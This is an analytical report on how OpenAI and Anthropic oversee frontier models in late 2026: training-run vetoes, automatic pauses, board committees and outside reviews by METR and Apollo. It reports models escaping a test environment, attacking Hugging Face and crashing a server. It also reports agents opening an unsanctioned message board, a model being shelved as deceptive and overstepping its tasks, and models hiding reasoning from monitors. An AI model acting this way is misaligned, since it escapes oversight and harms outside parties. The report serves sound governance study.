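5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, staff begin a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

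The dissenting report addresses the weakness that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety cases, because somebody would have the explicit job of looking for ways a run is unsafe. How well this works will depend on who gets the job, since a dissenter who reports to the executive in charge of the run may write a milder report than someone from another department.

The vetoes differ more sharply from the release procedure:

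| | Release | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Guidelines of September 2026 |
| Documents | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety case, dissenting report and response |
| Reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Research head or vice-president, head of safety, chief scientist |
| If one reviewer objects | The group can still recommend release | The run does not go ahead |
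| If the reviewers do not respond | Leadership can decide without them | Not specified |
| Chief executive's role | Makes the final decision | Not specified |

Under these guidelines, the head of safety, Saachi Jain, would have more formal power over a training run than the whole advisory group has over a release. There are good reasons to put the stronger check on training, since it happens before release and fewer people outside the research teams are watching it.

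The three people who hold vetoes are not equally independent. The research head or vice-president may be responsible for the run and is likely to want it to succeed. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants OpenAI's research to advance, although he has less reason to be attached to any single run. Jain is the only one of the three whose main job is safety.

Individual vetoes can also block safe training runs by mistake, which could discourage people from using them. As an invented example, suppose each of the three leaders would mistakenly block one safe run in 20, independently of the others. About one safe run in seven would then be blocked (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). A company that lost that many runs would probably press its reviewers to be more lenient or create a way around them.

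### Accountability and automatic pauses

The guidelines also call for research heads and vice-presidents in charge of training to be responsible for the safety cases of the runs they manage and for the response to any incident, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Their performance reviews should take both into account.

This could help a great deal, because a leader whose bonus and promotion depend only on better models has little reason to spend weeks on a safety case. But performance reviews can also encourage people to hide problems, because if each reported incident counts against a research head, the easiest way to get a good review is to report fewer. OpenAI would do better to judge leaders on how quickly they found and disclosed problems, and on whether the safety case was honest about its weak points.

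In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most urgent alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September guidelines add a separate rule that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

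| What the teams do | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody acknowledges the alert | The run pauses automatically |
| They acknowledge it and show that it is false | The run continues |
| They acknowledge it but cannot tell whether it is false | The teams are expected to pause the run |

The automatic pause is valuable because, unlike an ordinary veto, it does not need anyone to act. However, the last case in the table still depends on people, who may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run for an alert that could be false.

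Up to an hour could also pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. OpenAI can halt the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November account of its safeguards. Most of the possible delay therefore comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI avoids this delay when a model breaks the rule against internet access during training, because the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online.

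A pause cannot undo the effects a model has already had. Developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models, so a misaligned model's faults could spread to others. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace every such use and remove the effects if necessary.

### What is in force

In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. It called its proposals initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Both 卜 and 凤凰网 report that the company had begun to put the proposals into practice.

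| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Chief executive or designee makes the final release decision | In force since April 2025 |
| Teams expected to pause if they cannot dismiss an urgent alert within 30 minutes | In use by August 2026 |
| Automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | In use by November 2026 |
| Safety documentation and a dissenting report before a run | Guideline, with introduction under way |
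| Individual vetoes, performance reviews and automatic pause for unanswered alerts | Guideline, with introduction under way |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |
| A framework that codifies the training rules | In preparation |

According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI also had a programme for developing safety cases, which Jasmine Wang co-led until the company dismissed her.

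OpenAI has published no rule on whether Altman can override a veto. If "veto" has its ordinary meaning, a vetoed run cannot start until the leader who objected is satisfied. But Jain and Pachocki work for Altman, so he may be able to overrule them. Under the Preparedness Framework, he or his designee makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept a remaining risk. That framework applies to training only in limited circumstances, such as when a model is at the Critical threshold. For other runs, Altman would be relying on his general authority over staff as chief executive.

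The second reading is more likely to be true in practice unless the planned framework rules it out. A veto that Altman could override would still be useful, because he would have to act openly against a named colleague who had read the case and who could resign or go to the board. He could much more easily ignore the advice of a group whose members the public cannot name. OpenAI could strengthen the veto by requiring Altman to put any override in writing and send it to the directors before the training run begins.

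### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Three events in the summer and autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to tell who makes these decisions. First, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which produced the evidence for them, at the end of July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that this happened weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market flotation.

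OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether the Preparedness team still exists.

Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the full picture, which raises the question of who puts the whole case together. This matters especially for misalignment, because the danger often comes from a combination of abilities. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could disable the monitoring that its other safeguards depend on. A cybersecurity team might assess the hacking skills but miss the risk added by the ability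 to work alone.

Specialists may do better work inside the teams that know each subject best, and Jain can combine their findings. But she would then be in charge of much of the evidence as well as holding a veto over training, and she would probably miss anything her staff missed.

Neither side has identified who ordered the change. Under the Preparedness Framework, Leadership must provide the resources to carry it out, so Altman or his designee is formally accountable for the result, though that does not show that he made the decision.

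### The August 2026 training pause

The attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to stop some of its research. It immediately paused the use of frontier models on its research computers for work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller tests.

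Another reason for caution was Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under version 2 of the framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused but let some training continue under its strictest security rules. OpenAI could argue that a model that only might have reached the threshold does not count as Critical, or that the new security rules were the safeguards the framework required. It did not say in the announcement which it believed.

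OpenAI also did not say who made the decisions. Its announcement uses "we" throughout and does not mention Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the fast track for urgent risks, though this seems to be the kind of emergency the fast track is for. Forlini (2026) reports that Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. This shows that he helped explain the company's approach, but not that he ordered the pause. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for non-profit control of OpenAI, says "OpenAI employees" decided how quickly to resume training, but does not name them.

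The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. But OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company, whereas the vetoes it proposed six weeks later are supposed to stop a training run before something goes wrong. There is no public record of anyone using one of these vetoes.

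### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's clearest known refusal concerned a model's release. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

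This is direct evidence that concerns about misalignment can stop a launch at OpenAI. It also suggests that the company applies standards beyond the framework's thresholds, since a model can be too deceptive to launch even if it isn't capable of killing thousands of people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also lists alignment testing among the company's safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

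Jain explained the decision, but it is not known whether she made it. The advisory group may have recommended against release and Altman may have agreed, which would be the most reassuring possibility about his willingness to accept unwelcome advice. Jain may instead have stopped the launch herself, which would show that the head of safety can stop a release without Altman and has more power over releases than version 2 gives her. Or the team behind the model may have withdrawn it before anyone had to rule on it.

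The training vetoes do not explain the decision, because they apply to training runs, not launches. 凤凰网 reported on 29 September that OpenAI had also just paused training of its newest models, after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. A veto could apply to that kind of decision, but the article does not say who made it.

Deciding not to release a model also does not necessarily stop employees from using it. OpenAI has promised to explain its decisions about major deployments, but it has no clear duty to publish anything about a model it does not release, so the public may learn least about the releases that OpenAI rejects.

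## OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can halt a release that Sam Altman has approved, even if the model is below every danger threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The committee belongs to the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and Altman has not been a member since September 2024. Its power over releases is explicit, but OpenAI has published nothing that explicitly lets it stop a training run or stop employees from using a model.

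### From adviser to overseer

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, had left. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's complaint that the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". The committee was to advise the board on critical safety and security decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member and so helped advise the board on the safety of his own company. He sat alongside fellow directors Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

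Two more directors joined that summer. Paul Nakasone had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how to test whether AI models are robust. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, Altman was still a member, as were some of the company's technical experts.

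The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI then announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee". Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman and Taylor were no longer listed as members. The board had agreed the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

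According to the September announcement, the committee receives:

- briefings from company leadership on the safety evaluations of major releases
- regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models
- reports on how OpenAI monitors models after release
- regular contact with the safety and security teams

The contact with staff may be the most valuable of these, because the leaders who give the briefings are also the ones asking to release the model. Reports on future models could give directors time to object before the company sets a launch date. The committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

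OpenAI also promised a new framework for model launches that the committee would approve. Seven months later, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework put the chief executive or his designee in charge of changes to that framework. The promised framework may not be the Preparedness Framework, and the committee may have approved version 2 anyway. But if they are the same, the committee's role changed from approving the framework to overseeing decisions about it by the chief executive or his designee.

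### Approval, or only delay

OpenAI first described the committee's power as a veto, saying in September 2024 that the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay a release until their safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for a February 2025 summit in Paris, repeats this almost word for word.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October, provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

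Suppose Altman approves a model on Friday for launch on Monday, and the committee has not finished reading the evidence. The launch has to wait if it needs the committee's approval, but if the committee only has the power to delay launches, the model launches on Monday unless the directors object over the weekend.

The memorandum does not make clear which of these would happen, because the approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI had described that practice as a power to delay. But Kolter has testified that the committee carries out a "final review" of models, and *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Most likely, the committee reviews every major model before release and OpenAI would not normally launch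 one without its agreement. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it is unknown whether the company is obliged to wait.

The committee's authority also varies with the stage:

| Stage | Can the committee oversee it? | Can the committee stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, as "model development" | Not explicitly |
| Internal deployment | Probably, as "deployment" | Not explicitly |
| Release | Yes | Yes |
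| Release of a model below every risk threshold | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters a lot for misalignment because the committee could hold back a deceptive model that the framework alone would let OpenAI release.

One could reasonably argue that the committee can also stop training. It may "require mitigation measures", and halting a release is only the most drastic example the memorandum gives. Its approval right covers safety and security actions, which the memorandum connects to both development and deployment. If the committee believed a training run was dangerous, it could argue that pausing the run was a necessary mitigation.

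The argument against reading the memorandum to cover training runs is that it specifically names releases and could easily have named training runs too. The unpublished consent and contract might settle the question either way. The committee's authority over the stages before release is uncertain until it tries to stop a training run or OpenAI releases those documents.

### What Delaware and California required

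OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm, which the non-profit managed. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the non-profit with charitable projects and little say over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. They spent about a year negotiating changes to the plan.

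Under the structure that took effect on 28 October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee must stay part of the Foundation. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's.

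The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security.

Both states also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule covers everything the committee's members decide in that role. It is stricter than the balancing rule for directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

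The rule has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so a director could classify a hard question about a launch date as a business matter. Second, the rule applies to directors, and it is unclear whether it binds Altman, who is a director, when he approves releases as chief executive.

Some of the conditions are easier to check than others:

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
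|---|---|
| The committee belongs to the Foundation | Met |
| The chair is not a director of the company | Met |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026 | Apparently met in September |
| A contract gives the committee an approval right | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |

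California must receive a copy of the contract and any material amendments, as well as advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto over such a change, though the state could go to court if OpenAI broke the agreement.

Altman has no stated power to overrule the committee, and the contract should bind the company. The Foundation's full board, on which Altman has a vote, gave the committee its authority and could presumably narrow it after notifying California. The notice requirement is a real protection because it prevents the board from acting quietly, but the change would be legal unless a court found that it breached the directors' duty to the mission.

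The company's shareholders have limited influence over the committee. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they can dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a dismissal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74). Shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's directors, so they cannot remove Kolter.

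However, the Foundation has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it receives more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission rule should prevent that, because directors must ignore the financial interests of shareholders, including the Foundation. But a director might sincerely believe that more money for the Foundation's charitable work also serves the mission.

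OpenAI's reported plan to go public in 2027 or sooner makes these protections more important. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing.

### The members and their ties to OpenAI

OpenAI named four members in September 2024 and a fifth, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. It does not appear to have published a full list since Christiano joined. If the original four still serve, the committee looks like this:

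| Member | Background | Role at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Observer on the board |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and US government adviser | Non-voting observer on the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
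| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |

Three of the five therefore also help run the company they oversee. If the committee decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need one of the other three to vote with them to halt a release. The three have the same legal duty in either role, and they know the business better than an outsider would. But they may have supported a product plan as company directors before reviewing the model as committee members. The attorneys general require directors with both roles to take annual training on their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver.

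D'Angelo also has a commercial connection, because Quora has sold access to OpenAI's models through its chatbot app, Poe. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors across the two boards have business ties that could affect their judgement. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important OpenAI customers, though OpenAI has not said that either sits on the committee.

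Christiano's appointment is the most significant change for misalignment since 2024. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models using people's judgements of their answers. The OpenAI Foundation says he will keep his post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

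Christiano also openly disagrees with the industry's assessment of its own safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that AI developers, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He worries that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

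A reviewer with those views is likely to ask hard questions about a safety case that depends on a model behaving well in tests. Christiano could explain to the other members why such tests might mislead them, which none of Anthropic's four trustees is obviously equipped to do. But he has only one vote, and he used to work at OpenAI, although he left five years before joining its board.

His arrival also appears to satisfy the requirement for a second Foundation-only director, about seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum refers to "at least one current" Foundation director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's wording doesn't have this ambiguity.

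The members work part-time, so the lack of staff may limit them more than the lack of formal power. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable help free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much is reasonable. The committee could probably have its own analysts if the board wanted. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, and its known hires work on grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", which leaves out the Foundation's most important power over the company.

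OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, but does not appear to have published its membership or powers. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October 2026 letter to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group as bodies responsible for overseeing safety. The council seems to be separate from the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee, whose members must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year.

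### GPT-4 in India

A board can block a deployment only if it knows about it. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before anyone outside the companies used them. According to published accounts, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without that approval. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

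Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the Deployment Safety Board in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Elon Musk's xAI.

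Campbell makes a good point about precedent. Skipping a review does little damage if the model is harmless, but people who have skipped one without consequences may do it again with a harmful model. The test in India began without the Deployment Safety Board, so nobody had to overrule it.

The protections that the attorneys general negotiated would only partly prevent a repeat. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that the company's directors receive, but this would not help if management told those directors nothing, as reportedly happened in 2022. The committee's direct contact with safety staff is the better protection, since an employee told the directors about India, but it depends on employees feeling free to speak.

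### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The non-profit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It had the legal authority to do this without anyone else's consent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

The directors had underestimated how much they depended on employees and investors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that some investors considered suing the directors. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with few employees, and the same researchers would have built the same models outside the board's authority.

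The directors also gave the public and staff very little explanation, perhaps for good legal reasons, so employees had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and believing an accusation without details. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside investigation, and the board said it had "full confidence" in his leadership.

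Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring to this episode. The restructuring left the non-profit with less control over the business than it had in 2023, although the attorneys general preserved its authority over safety. A board that loses a confrontation may therefore have less power in later disputes, which gives directors a reason to avoid confrontations they might not win.

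The committee has some advantages over the 2023 board. Delaying a model is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees can keep working during a delay. Agreements with two states also expressly allow the committee to halt a release. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition called Pacing the Frontier, so some staff might welcome a delay.

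These advantages shrink as the stakes rise. If the committee blocked a model that OpenAI needed to go public, investors could lose billions of dollars and employees' shares could fall in value. The directors would have the legal power to insist, as they did in 2023, but their position would be stronger if they could show staff the specific weakness in the safety case and what would have to change before release.

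### The delays on record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback. The jury later sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

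The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic named Weissman as calling the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal delays described under oath partly answer this criticism, since they are evidence of influence. The informal delays may matter as much, because a company that expects questions has a reason to prepare better answers. The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that caused little disruption.

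In his published testimony, Kolter does not say which models were delayed, when, for how long or why. The concerns could have been about biological weapons or cybersecurity rather than misalignment. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly identified model whose release the committee delayed or changed, and there is no sign that the committee made the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

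The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the part of the committee's authority that is least clear, because the models were still inside OpenAI. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents begin using an unsanctioned message board inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it is "not required" |
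| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |

The agents' message board started on the day Kolter described in court how the committee delays releases. Someone could have stopped the evaluation on at least two later occasions, neither of which involved a release. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told its members about the warning signs beforehand. Сизов reports that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents when Christiano joined in September.

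OpenAI must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and the first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to include when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model. Naming the two delayed models and explaining each delay would reveal few commercial secrets, especially if both models have since gone on sale, and would show whether the committee has ever held back a model because of misalignment.

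## Outside reviewers, employees and regulators as checks on the approvers

Outside evaluators, employees and governments can expose a weak safety case at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but none of them has to agree before the company deploys a model. Evaluators depend on the company for access and often need its permission to publish their findings. Employees see more but can lose their jobs for speaking out. Regulators can punish a company for breaking its promises, but usually after the harm has occurred.

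### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments since 2025. In three of those reviews it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found fault with how Anthropic had argued for it or presented the evidence:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little sabotage risk (2025) | Agreed | Adequate overall, with three significant problems |
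| Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose very little risk from automating research (February 2026) | Agreed, partly because of later evidence | Inadequate |
| Anthropic's models pose little catastrophic risk from automating research (August 2026) | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), involved the most cooperation. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR interviewed staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

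METR's main disagreement concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on bad aims by something like instinct, without writing anything incriminating for a monitor to find, though it considered this unlikely in such a limited model. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems and the final version 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of them. METR's review led Anthropic to improve the argument before publishing it, even though METR had no veto.

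The 2026 reviews came later in the process. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 12 March, a month after Anthropic determined that the model was below its threshold. In its review of the February Risk Report, published on 8 May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in which the company counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

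If METR is right, Anthropic reached a correct conclusion from evidence that did not support it, which should worry the people who approve Risk Reports. This mistake has limited consequences while models are too weak to do much harm, but the same standard of evidence would eventually let a dangerous model through.

METR's access has also varied. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August argument about misalignment using only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had suppressed the review, readers might not have learned that it existed.

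### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The size of that speedup also determines whether the company has crossed its most important threshold.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic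 could turn down individual requests.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
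| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far beyond a doubling. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team shared it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

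METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the private indicators, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

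A measurement of 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2, and the difference matters only because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

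METR may have hastened Anthropic's announcement, five days later, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's warning of 2 November came before METR published, but the company had probably seen the draft by then, because it had the right to redact it. Anthropic gave a different reason, its expectations about future models.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to check whether the acceleration will continue.

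Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Brinsa identifies him as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he appears to have taken the post back from Jared Kaplan, who succeeded him in 2024. The concern that the officer is also a co-founder with a large stake would apply to either man.

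McCandlish's argument is strong, because a published recipe for faster AI research could make every developer more dangerous. But it supports secrecy towards competitors, and Anthropic could still show the evidence in confidence to people with the power to act on it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. The redactions in the 2025 pilot were much smaller, and Anthropic had asked METR to judge them publicly. METR found them justified then, but in November 2026 it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

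Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion, and nothing obliged Anthropic to continue. METR needs the companies' goodwill because AI developers give it access and tokens for its research. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

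This dependence is also a reason not to give METR, in its present form, a veto. A company could choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and no public body would be responsible for the decision. Anthropic is less likely to switch to a more lenient evaluator because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to approve reviewers.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gives three reasons why this is not enough: a model can do damage before release, it may behave differently in a test, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo argues that final tests could not have caught the problem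 behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their plan to investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it, which matters a lot for a safety case that relies on monitoring.

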